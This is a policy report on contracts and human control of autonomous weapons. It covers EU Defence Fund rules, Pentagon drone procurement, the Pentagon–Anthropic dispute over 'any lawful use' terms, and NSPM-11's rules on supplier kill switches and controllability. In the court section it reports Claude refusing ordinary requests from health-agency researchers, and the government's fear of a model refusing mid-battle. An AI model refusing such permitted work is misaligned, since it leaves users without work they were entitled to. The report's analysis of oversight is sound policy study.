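| Written requirement | States the 90 per cent and the test that proves it | Chooses a radio and display that can meet it, and prices them |
| Scoring of bids | Gives points for operators' results, or rejects bids below a minimum | Spends on the interface as well as on range |
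| Contract clauses | Makes the requirement binding, perhaps by citing a design standard | Imposes the same duties on subcontractors and keeps evidence |
| Payment milestones | Holds back money until operators pass | Tries the display on soldiers early |
| Acceptance | Tests the version delivered and rejects failures | Freezes the software and runs the same test first |
| Data and changes | Inspects training data and approves new versions | Documents its data and holds updates until the buyer agrees |

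The written requirement influences the most design decisions. If the ministry adds the 90 per cent figure after signing the contract, the company can normally ask for more money and time.

Even when a contract requires human control, scoring that gives too much weight to price can favour the bid with weaker control. Suppose one company offers the munition at $20,000, and its operators reject half of the wrong targets. A rival charges $22,000 for a version with a better display, whose operators reject 90 per cent. The ministry gives up to 50 points for price, in proportion to the lowest bid, and up to 10 for the share of wrong targets rejected. The bids are otherwise equal. The rival scores about 4.5 points less on price and 4 more on control, so the cheaper munition wins. With 40 points for price and 20 for control, the rival wins by more than 4 points. A minimum score for control is safer,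 because a bidder that fails it cannot compensate with a lower price.

The size of a withheld payment also affects whether a company corrects a fault. An order for 2,000 munitions at $20,000 each is worth $40 million. If correcting the display costs $3 million and the ministry has withheld 5 per cent, or $2 million, the company may prefer to lose the payment. It has a much better reason to correct the fault if the ministry is holding 20 per cent, or $8 million.

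In American government contracts, acceptance is normally final except for hidden defects, fraud and gross mistakes amounting to fraud. The operators' test therefore has to come before acceptance. After acceptance, the buyer relies mainly on its rights to inspect data and approve changes. If the buyer lacked these rights, a supplier could retrain the recognition software, and the test result would apply to a version no longer in use.

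Public tenders that state the operator's role in such detail are hard to find, partly because armed forces restrict access to their detailed requirements. In a much vaguer notice of February 2019, the US Army invited companies to discuss ATLAS, a system intended to help armoured vehicles find, identify and engage targets at least three times faster than crews could by hand. After critical press coverage, the army added that the work remained subject to the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, but it gave companies no measure for the quality of the crew's judgment.

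### The European Defence Fund's exclusion

The clearest existing rule sets a condition of eligibility for the European Defence Fund, which spends about €1 billion a year on joint military research and development. Article 10(6) of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021) bars the fund from paying to develop lethal autonomous weapons that attack people, if those weapons lack "the possibility for meaningful human control" over which targets they choose and engage in such "strikes against humans". The fund can still support "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes".

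In May 2018, Parliament had already tried to exclude fully autonomous weapons from a €500 million forerunner of the European Defence Fund, but it gave way in negotiations, according to EUobserver. The European Commission's first proposal for the fund mentioned such weapons only in its preamble. Parliament then added a binding provision, which the negotiators changed before all 27 member states voted for the regulation, according to Turek's *The European Defence Fund* (2024), a paper for the group Article 36.

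The changes narrowed the rule. Parliament's version excluded weapons "without meaningful human control" over selecting and attacking "individual targets". The final text excludes a weapon only if it lacks the *possibility* of such control, so a munition with an approval mode that soldiers can switch off might qualify for funding. It also drops the words "individual targets", which makes it easier for a company to argue that an officer controls selection by choosing the area, the hour and the target profile.

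The words "against humans" were also added and seem to exclude munitions that search for equipment, but it is unclear whether an attack on a crewed tank counts as a strike against humans. The regulation defines 24 terms, but not "lethal autonomous weapons" or "meaningful human control".

The funding rules also leave a gap before anyone builds a weapon, because the fund supports components and general technologies. A project to improve image recognition might develop no weapon, but its results could later go into a munition that the fund would have refused to support.

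The exception for countermeasures adds little if it covers only interceptors that shoot down missiles, since those do not strike people. It would matter if it also covered a gun that fires at intruders around a base. A company could call the gun a defensive countermeasure, though the word more naturally describes decoys, jammers and interceptors.

| Weapon | Could the fund support it? |
|---|---|
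| Munition that searches for air-defence radars | Probably, even though a strike may kill the crew |
| Munition that searches for soldiers by body shape, with no operator approval | Probably not, unless choosing the time and place counts as enough control |
| The same munition with an optional approval mode | Arguable, because control is possible |
| Ship's gun that fires only at missiles | Yes, as far as this rule is concerned |
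| Gun that fires at people approaching a base | Depends on the meaning of "countermeasures" |

A separate sentence in the same article excludes products that international law prohibits. From this, Turek infers that lawmakers thought existing law did not adequately cover autonomous weapons. That is plausible, but they may also have wanted to withhold subsidies from weapons they considered lawful. The preamble, in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476*, makes eligibility subject to developments in international law, so a future treaty could narrow what the fund supports even if the regulation is not amended.

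Turek calls the regulation the first binding international act to explicitly address autonomy in weapons, and notes that some governments that opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in Geneva accepted it in the regulation. Accepting it there committed them to less, because the rule restricts only one European budget and each government can still develop an excluded weapon with its own money.

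### How the Commission screens projects

Applicants first assess the ethics of their own proposal. Under the Commission's guidelines, they state which of a weapon's functions will be automated or autonomous, and whether artificial intelligence could make it indiscriminate. If the software supports people's decisions, applicants must explain "how humans will maintain meaningful control" over the most important parts of the process. This comes closer than the ATLAS notice to a published requirement for the human role, but neither sets figures.

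The Commission then screens the proposal with independent experts and may order a fuller assessment if it raises serious ethical issues. Under the regulation, the Commission must reject ethically unacceptable proposals and write conditions for sensitive work into the funding agreement. Those conditions could, for example, require a consortium to prove, before it starts work on a second prototype, that soldiers can abort an attack.

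The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the European Defence Fund* (2025) reports that the Commission screened 142 proposals from the 2021 to 2023 calls and carried out six full assessments. Screening can end in clearance, conditional clearance or referral for a full assessment. The evaluation's account of the procedure identifies no project that the Commission refused or changed because of autonomy, and no such case seems to be publicly known. The six assessments may have concerned other matters, since the questionnaire also covers human tissue, personal data and the environment.

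A refusal would be hard to detect from outside. The Commission found between 10 and 15 per cent of proposals inadmissible or ineligible in those years, but that figure combines every reason, including missing paperwork. In the 2024 round, companies and institutes submitted 295 proposals. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 24.9.2025* (2025) lists 60 winners and a reserve of 23, and gives no reasons why the other 212 failed. The winners' entries also contain little detail. For example, the entry for iMUGS2, a project on unmanned ground vehicles led by the Estonian company Milrem, lists a grant of almost €50 million but does not describe what the operators will do.

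Critics doubt that the checks are strict. ENAAT (2025), a European network of groups opposed to the arms trade, complains of secrecy, lobbying and too much reliance on what applicants say about themselves. In 2024 it requested the ethics papers for 101 projects and then appealed for the release of three documents, according to correspondence in its *Ethics screening and assessments under the European Defence Fund*. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry because the European Commission relied largely on the experts' own declarations about conflicts of interest. The Commission, which keeps the experts' names secret, told the Ombudsman that its rules on such conflicts were stricter than in other programmes. It has since promised to keep structured records of its decisions on them, according to the Ombudsman.

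There may be few assessments because companies that know the rule do not propose forbidden weapons, so the low number does not prove the critics right. Publishing anonymous summaries would help show whether the rule deters such proposals or the screening is lax. Turek suggests that the fund's officials explain in international talks how they apply the test. This would also help engineers, who now have to guess what counts as a "possibility" of control.

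The fund makes little use of its other means of promoting human control. None of the regulation's six main criteria for scoring proposals concerns human control, so a better display for operators earns points only if the evaluators count it as innovation or quality. Payments offer more scope for encouraging such work. For some grants, the Commission pays a fixed sum when the consortium completes each package of work, and one package could be a trial with operators. Member states can also appoint a project manager, whom the Commission must consult about progress before it pays.

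The exclusion applies to a growing share of drone work. Defense News (2026) reported that 57 projects worth €1.07 billion were selected in the 2025 call, with drones and autonomy among the priorities. Ukrainian companies have been able to take part since an amendment of December 2025, so the rule now covers their EU-funded projects, but not those that Ukraine pays for itself.

The fund runs only until the end of 2027. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation establishing European Competitiveness Fund (ECF)* (2026), a negotiating position that governments agreed in June, would repeal the 2021 regulation. The exclusion will therefore continue only if negotiators include it in the new law.

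### How contracts strengthened the private security code

Governments have already used contracts to enforce a voluntary code in another industry, private security. In September 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater working for the US State Department shot dead 17 people in Baghdad's Nisour Square, by the Iraqi government's count. Fifty-eight security companies signed an international code of conduct in 2010. It limited their guards' use of force and committed the companies to vet and train guards and report incidents.

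By September 2013, more than 700 companies had signed the code. That month its supporters launched an association to certify members, monitor their conduct and handle complaints, but only about 135 companies joined at the start. Some of the others may have been slow to join, but the difference suggests that many were more willing to sign the code than to accept supervision.

An industry body used Pentagon money to develop PSC.1, an American management standard based partly on the code. Auditors could check whether a company vetted its guards, accounted for its weapons and investigated shootings. The Pentagon's contracts required security companies working for it abroad to comply with PSC.1. The State Department required membership of the association for its main contract to protect diplomats. Switzerland went further in 2015, when a law required companies based there to join the code if they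 provided security services abroad.

A company that wanted this work now had to keep records, pay auditors and fix the problems they found. If it ignored the code, it risked losing its largest customers, whereas before it had mainly risked bad publicity. This does not prove that guards fired fewer unjustified shots, because certification mainly tests a company's management. Companies such as Russia's Wagner Group, which did not need American contracts, could also ignore the code if they worked for governments that did not care about it.

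Armed forces could use the same method with weapons makers. The Commission's interim evaluation describes national governments and armed forces as the only buyers and users of defence products, so a condition set by several large buyers would apply to most of the industry. Buyers could require independent auditors to examine a company's test records, its control of software versions and its procedure for reporting failures. These audits would also provide the outside checks that the existing voluntary codes lack.

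The comparison with security companies is weaker for the attack itself. A security company employs the guard who shoots, so it can train and dismiss that person, whereas a weapons maker is no longer involved when an officer launches its munition. The contract can require the maker to supply a useful display and a working abort link, but the officer's superiors decide whether there is time to use them. An audit of the supplier therefore has to be combined with rules for the army.

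The governments that hired guards also had good reason to want restraint, because each unjustified shooting damaged their diplomacy. An army that is losing drones to jamming may instead want less human involvement. Auditors had definite procedures to check under PSC.1, but they would first need a comparable agreed standard for how well a weapon's operator must be able to judge its targets, and none exists.

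### Buying for speed and numbers

The Pentagon's present purchasing plans reward quick delivery and low cost. The administration requested $53.6 billion for fiscal 2027 to expand drone production, MeriTalk reports. It sought the money through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. House appropriators called wider use of reconciliation for defence spending "risky and uncoordinated" and preferred annual bills for recurring purchases. The Senate committee's annual bill contained $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including $3 billion for a Pentagon group that develops and buys drones and $2 billion for the counter-drone task force. The administration and Senate figures cover different things, so they are not directly comparable. Annual bills give Congress a regular opportunity to attach conditions to the money, including requirements for human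 control.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command may become a powerful buyer. Its mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while "winning the cost exchange", according to the memo of 30 November 2026 that Vincent obtained. This means making the enemy spend more on stopping or replacing equipment than the United States spends on drones. The mission statement does not mention human judgment. Officials must consult Congress by 31 December about the command's powers to buy weapons. If Congress does not legislate, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo.

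A program's mission affects its contracts because it affects what managers report. A manager who has to show thousands of drones by a certain date will hesitate to delay a delivery because of a problem with the operators' display. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy would still apply, but it leaves the detailed requirement to the people buying the weapon.

Faster contracting routes add to the problem. Under an "other transaction" agreement, the Pentagon can buy a prototype without following most of the ordinary procurement rules. If it chose the company competitively and the prototype succeeds, it can usually order production from that company without another competition. This speed is useful when jamming changes every month. But many standard clauses don't apply automatically, so contracting officials have to ask for data rights and control over software changes during a short negotiation.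 A weak term in the prototype agreement can persist through years of production.

Human control can be affordable even in large orders. If a tenth of the $53.6 billion bought munitions at $20,000 each, the Pentagon would get 268,000. All of them could run the same software, so testers would have to examine each software version rather than each munition. A $3 million trial with operators would add about $11 to the price of each munition. The main difficulty is that a two-month trial can delay the whole order.

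Central purchasing could strengthen human control, although it could also spread a poor clause to every contract. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reported that Hegseth had ordered a single manager for offensive and defensive unmanned systems, who would answer directly to senior leadership. One office could write a good clause on operator testing and put it in every contract, and suppliers could then design one display for several customers.

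### Ways around a contract

A ministry can waive its own contract conditions. American officials may accept goods that do not meet the contract if they decide this is in the government's interest, usually for a lower price. For example, the army might accept a munition at a discount and field it even though operators reject only 70 per cent of wrong targets. Civilians near the target would have no right to challenge that decision, which the company would have no reason to oppose. The European exclusion is stricter because Article 10(6) gives officials no power to waive it, though they can interpret it generously.

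Secrecy makes such decisions hard to discover. But publishing the pass mark for a munition's operators and whether the weapon met it would tell an enemy little. If even that is too sensitive, a parliamentary committee could see the figures and any waiver in private.

The European regulation also leaves a gap on exports, because member states remain free to decide their own export policies. A company could develop an eligible munition with EU support, use its own money to add a mode for attacking people, and sell that version abroad if its government allowed it. The regulation's rules on transferring ownership of the results protect European technology, not people in the buyer's wars. They require notice before a company transfers ownership to most countries outside the EU, and repayment if the transfer harms European security interests.

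Companies such as Anduril design weapons with investors' money and offer armed forces a nearly finished product. The buyer therefore cannot shape the initial requirements, and may have weaker rights to the software because it did not fund the development. It can still refuse to buy, which is a serious threat to a company with few other lawful customers. A ministry can also influence private designs by publishing its minimum standards early, because investors will not want to fund a product that the main customer must reject.

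All these measures depend on a buyer that wants to use them. A ministry that wants fewer restrictions can leave human control out of the requirement or insist on "any lawful use", and a supplier that wants tighter limits then has to negotiate for them or decline the contract. In that case, someone with authority over the ministry has to require human control. A legislature, for instance, could fund 1,000 munitions at first and withhold the rest of the money until independent testers report how many wrong targets the operators rejected.

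## The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over limits on use

"Any lawful use" is a contract term that lets the government use a product for any purpose the law allows. In January 2026 the Pentagon decided to include it in all its AI contracts. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, would accept it only with two exceptions.

### The January order

Defense Secretary Hegseth announced the policy on 9 January 2026 in a strategy memorandum of the Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's current name. He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until 8 July, to add "any lawful use" wording to every contract for AI services. The department must also use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A usage policy is a supplier's list of uses it forbids its customers.

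Two other parts of the memorandum affect human control. Hegseth wants the latest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. To show in 30 days that a model fails less than once in a thousand attempts, testers would have to run 100 trials a day without a failure. They could run that many with recorded images, but would struggle to with soldiers at a screen. Hegseth also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

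### Two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The best public account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on emails and sworn statements. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but they had always "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

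These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them or seeing how the Pentagon used its model. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), however, reported that the company had also built safeguards into Claude. Both accounts may be partly right, because training affects which requests a model refuses even when no filter enforces the contract.

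In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give all three million Pentagon staff access to AI models. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording for three months with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael's office is one of the three that must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins.

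In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". He acknowledged that they might prove critical for national defence, but called today's most capable models "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He wrote that he had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but that it had not accepted.

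He objected to mass surveillance because American agencies can legally buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine these records into a picture of anyone's life.

The exception for weapons was narrower than the public argument suggested, because it covered only weapons that take people out of the loop "entirely". It did not cover a ship's gun that a sailor watches and can stop, or software that proposes targets to an officer. The exception would therefore not have prevented the reported use of Claude to identify targets in Iran. It would not have protected the ambulance in the earlier example either, because an operator approved that strike.

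### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, shutting it out of defence work, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

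The Pentagon then sent its final offer, which Anthropic said had "made virtually no progress" on either exception, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or "to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", Common Dreams reported. If so, the exceptions would not have blocked any use the Pentagon was planning. But the law would also have prohibited much of what Anthropic wanted to prevent, unless the law changed or the two sides understood "mass surveillance" and "human involvement" differently.

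At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the firm a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the armed forces. On 3 March he formally designated the firm a supply-chain risk under two separate statutes. OpenAI had by then reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

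The department did not act as though Claude were dangerous to use. It required Anthropic to keep supplying the model for up to six months, as the company complained in a motion summarised in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It also kept negotiating after the ban and wrote that the two sides were "very close". However, an army that depends on a tool may need months to replace it, so continued use does not prove that the department invented its concerns.

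### Two courts and two statutes

On 9 March, Anthropic sued in San Francisco over one statute and in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, over the other. It won the first case and lost the second.

| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 act on supply-chain security |
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
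| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish a critic | Because the company refused a contract term |
| Failure to give proper notice | Violated the company's right to due process | Harmless error |
| Result | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation stands, by two votes to one |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures in March, and the *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), filed by TechNet and other industry groups, notes that this order went to a federal appeals court in April. By the time of her final ruling, the government had largely abandoned its main technical claim, that Anthropic could get into Claude through a back door after the Pentagon had installed it. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that the department could no longer trust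 a company that criticised it in the press. Lin found that the measures were unlawful retaliation for speech, but accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

In April, the judges in Washington refused to suspend the designation. They weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war. In September, the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), they relied on evidence that Claude had turned down requests from one agency's researchers and that the company had said a possible operation would violate its terms. The government feared deaths if a model refused to cooperate during a battle. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented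 because she thought this statute also required malicious intent.

Both pieces of evidence are less clear than they first appear. The refusals seem to be those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency that was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The claim about an operation conflicts with Amodei's statement that the company had "never raised objections to particular military operations". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority also thought it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. That would be true of every company that supplies AI models.

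The two courts interpreted different statutes, so their legal conclusions can both be right. They disagree more directly about motive, and the record contains evidence for both views. Hegseth's ultimatum was about a contract term, whereas the president's message was about the company's politics. Anthropic's refusal to accept the term could explain why the Pentagon excluded Claude from its own systems, but it does not explain a ban on selling Claude to a defence contractor's payroll department.

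The designation that the Washington court upheld remains in force, but contractors must remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court does not appear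 to have decided on the request by 4 December.

Michael has not softened his view. On 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk because its terms prohibit battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those prohibitions are much wider than the two in the court record. He may have been referring to the company's ordinary commercial terms.

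### What the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI's agreement of February 2026 seems to be the only rival contract whose wording on weapons is public, and the company published only extracts. More than 100 Google employees asked their company for limits like Anthropic's, but there is no evidence that they got them. Hegseth's remark that other suppliers had never raised such concerns suggests that some accepted the standard term unchanged.

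OpenAI's clause bars its system from independently directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The table compares this clause with the standard term and Anthropic's exception, assuming that each use complies with the law of armed conflict.

| Situation | "Any lawful use" | OpenAI's clause | Anthropic's exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer approves targets that software proposes | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
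| Officials approve a munition that finds its own targets after launch | Allowed | Probably allowed, since the directive requires judgment and does not mention control | Forbidden, unless the launch officer counts as being in the loop |
| The Pentagon abolishes its directive on autonomy in weapons | Allowed | Disputed; depends on whether the contract preserves the old rules | Still forbidden |
| Congress requires that a person can stop every attack, and the munition has no radio | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

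OpenAI's clause therefore adds almost no restrictions on weapons beyond those in existing law and policy. Its main additional effect would be the one in the third row, if OpenAI is right that its contract locks in the rules as they stood in February 2026. The company's cloud safeguards may restrict the Pentagon more, but a presidential memorandum has since made them harder to keep.

None of the three wordings deals with an operator who approves everything. The first row treats a careful review and a ten-second formality alike.

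### What NSPM-11 asks of engineers

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on artificial intelligence in national security. It applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. Two of its rules address the worries behind the dispute, though it does not name Anthropic.

The first requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, disable it, degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes this as a ban on "kill switches".

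Anthropic's two exceptions would not have broken this rule by themselves, because they were promises by the customer and the company had no switch to enforce them. NSPM-11 forbids such a switch, and the January order also forbids such promises.

The second rule requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. An agency head can make exceptions of up to one year, but must report each exception to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. The memorandum does not specify how many incidents make a pattern, or whether an exception can be renewed.

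NSPM-11 also requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines all four words. The second column below lists likely engineering responses, which the memorandum does not prescribe.

| Requirement | What an engineer would do | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| No supplier can disable or degrade the system | Run the model on government computers; remove licence checks that contact the supplier | Whether a contractual promise is enough for a model on the supplier's servers |
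| No material change without approval | Have the system reject any update that lacks the government's digital signature; keep the last approved version | Which changes are "material" |
| Contracts may end; exceptions last a year at most | Build a standard interface, and test a second model in advance | What counts as a pattern of conduct |
| Steerable: people can shape its internal behaviour to pursue given objectives | Change the instructions many times and measure how often the behaviour follows | Who sets the objectives |
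| Controllable: people can monitor it and take corrective action "as needed" | Provide a status display, a log and an abort command | Whether correction must be possible before the strike |
| Reliable and robust | Measure failures in stated conditions, then outside them | What failure rate is acceptable |

If an army targeting program sends every drone image to a model on the supplier's servers, the supplier could stop the program by closing one account. A contract can forbid this, but the supplier would still have the ability, which is what the memorandum addresses. The army could solve the problem by running its own copy of the model, but that would remove any filters and staff the supplier used to detect forbidden uses, including those OpenAI relies on.

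The rule limits suppliers and enemies, but a commander may still call off an attack. Engineers who remove a supplier's remote off-switch therefore have to preserve the operator's abort command, preferably with keys that only the armed forces hold. A careless team could remove both and still comply with the memorandum.

The rule on changes could improve human control. In the earlier example of the radar munition, a contractor updated the signature library and nobody told the launch officer's unit. Under NSPM-11, a government official would have had to approve that update. But that official may be far from the unit, so the army would still have to train the operators on each update.

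A steerable system follows changed instructions. For example, an officer might tell a targeting program to search for armoured vehicles, and then to ignore those within 500 metres of a hospital. If testers make 300 such changes and the program follows every one, its true failure rate in similar cases is below about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. But a system that follows lawful instructions perfectly will also follow a mistaken one, so steerability does not replace a check on the target.

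The definition of "controllable" is broader than it appears. It covers a weapon whose operator can abort a dive, but arguably also one whose software an army corrects for the following night after studying the damage in the morning. Engineers who want the stricter meaning must include a deadline in the requirement, for instance that an abort command takes effect within one second.

Requiring an annual exception also creates a practical deadline for replacing a model. If building, testing and reviewing a replacement takes 14 months, a programme that starts this work only when its supplier loses favour will be without a model for two months. Hegseth already asked in his January order for interfaces that let other companies replace a component, and a programme that tests a second model every year could switch much faster.

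The memorandum gives nobody a right to sue, so a civilian could not enforce the word "controllable". EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the memorandum of paying lip service to constitutional rights. Small Wars Journal notes that the memorandum keeps the previous administration's language on human accountability but drops several layers of review before deployment.

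### "Commanders must decide"

The government's argument begins with who has authority over military decisions. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* holds that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the public. Amodei agrees in principle that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions.

The other half of the argument is about dependability. A unit that plans an operation around a model has to know that the model will respond. The Institute argues that if the supplier can withhold or change the model, the risk exists even when the supplier means no harm. This worry is reasonable, because a refusal leaves an officer under fire without the tool whether it comes from sabotage, a moral scruple or a poorly trained filter.

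The argument from authority depends on who writes the law. The Pentagon cannot rewrite the Constitution, an act of Congress or the Geneva Conventions. But the human role in autonomous weapons depends on the department's own directive, and NSPM-11 has ordered a new version. The Barrier Removal Board can waive non-statutory requirements, which might include parts of the directive. Because the directive is an internal rule, a use that breaks it may not count as unlawful under the contract.

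A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" therefore accepts whatever limit its customer sets on this question, now or later. The limit has some democratic authority because the president is elected, but it would have far more if Congress had debated and voted on it. NSPM-11 replaced the previous administration's memorandum and its associated guidance in one sentence, without a vote.

The argument from dependability does not have this weakness, because soldiers need tools that work whatever the rules are. It justifies choosing another supplier or demanding a copy of the model that the supplier cannot switch off, but it hardly justifies the government's decision to bar contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to the armed forces.

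### "The models are not ready"

Anthropic's claim about reliability does not depend on the law. A model that mistakes ambulances for army trucks in snow will do so whatever the directive requires. A company also knows its own product's faults better than most customers do. The government's lawyers unintentionally gave this claim some support at a July hearing by describing AI models as "so staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). They were arguing for caution about a supplier, but an opaque model is also poorly suited to choosing targets without supervision.

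The claim is about present models, however, and reliability can be measured. The company based its judgment on its own training and testing, which the Pentagon may dispute. A better clause might end the exception for a particular weapon once independent testers had shown that it chose wrong targets less often than an agreed rate under listed conditions. The two sides would then argue about test results. Such a clause would not resolve the dispute over the surveillance exception, because Amodei objects that the law itself permits too much. On surveillance, the company wants stricter limits than the legislature has set, so the objection that nobody elected it is stronger.

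Unlike "any lawful use", a fixed exception stays the same when the Pentagon revises its policy. But companies revise their policies too. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations, and Google and OpenAI had already deleted broader bans. Since Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude, its exception would also have depended on the Pentagon's honesty. It would have done little to stop an official determined to violate it, though it would have given a scrupulous official a reason to refuse an order.

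Anthropic also argues that a seller may decline to sell. Hardly anyone disputes that basic point. Amodei called the choice of contractors the department's prerogative and offered to help it move to another supplier, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could leave. The court dispute is over what the government may do to a company that refuses, beyond switching suppliers. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the ruling in Washington could allow the government to exclude American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with operational needs, even if they have no hostile intent.

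The dispute could affect weapons makers as well as AI developers. For example, a drone manufacturer might build in a boundary that operators cannot override, because it does not trust its recognition software over towns. The Pentagon might now treat that boundary as a supplier's limit on something it needs. The manufacturer would be safer if it persuaded the Pentagon to include the boundary in the written requirement, along with the test results that justify it. The limit would then be the government's, so the company could not remove it alone to please another customer, although the Pentagon could still remove it.
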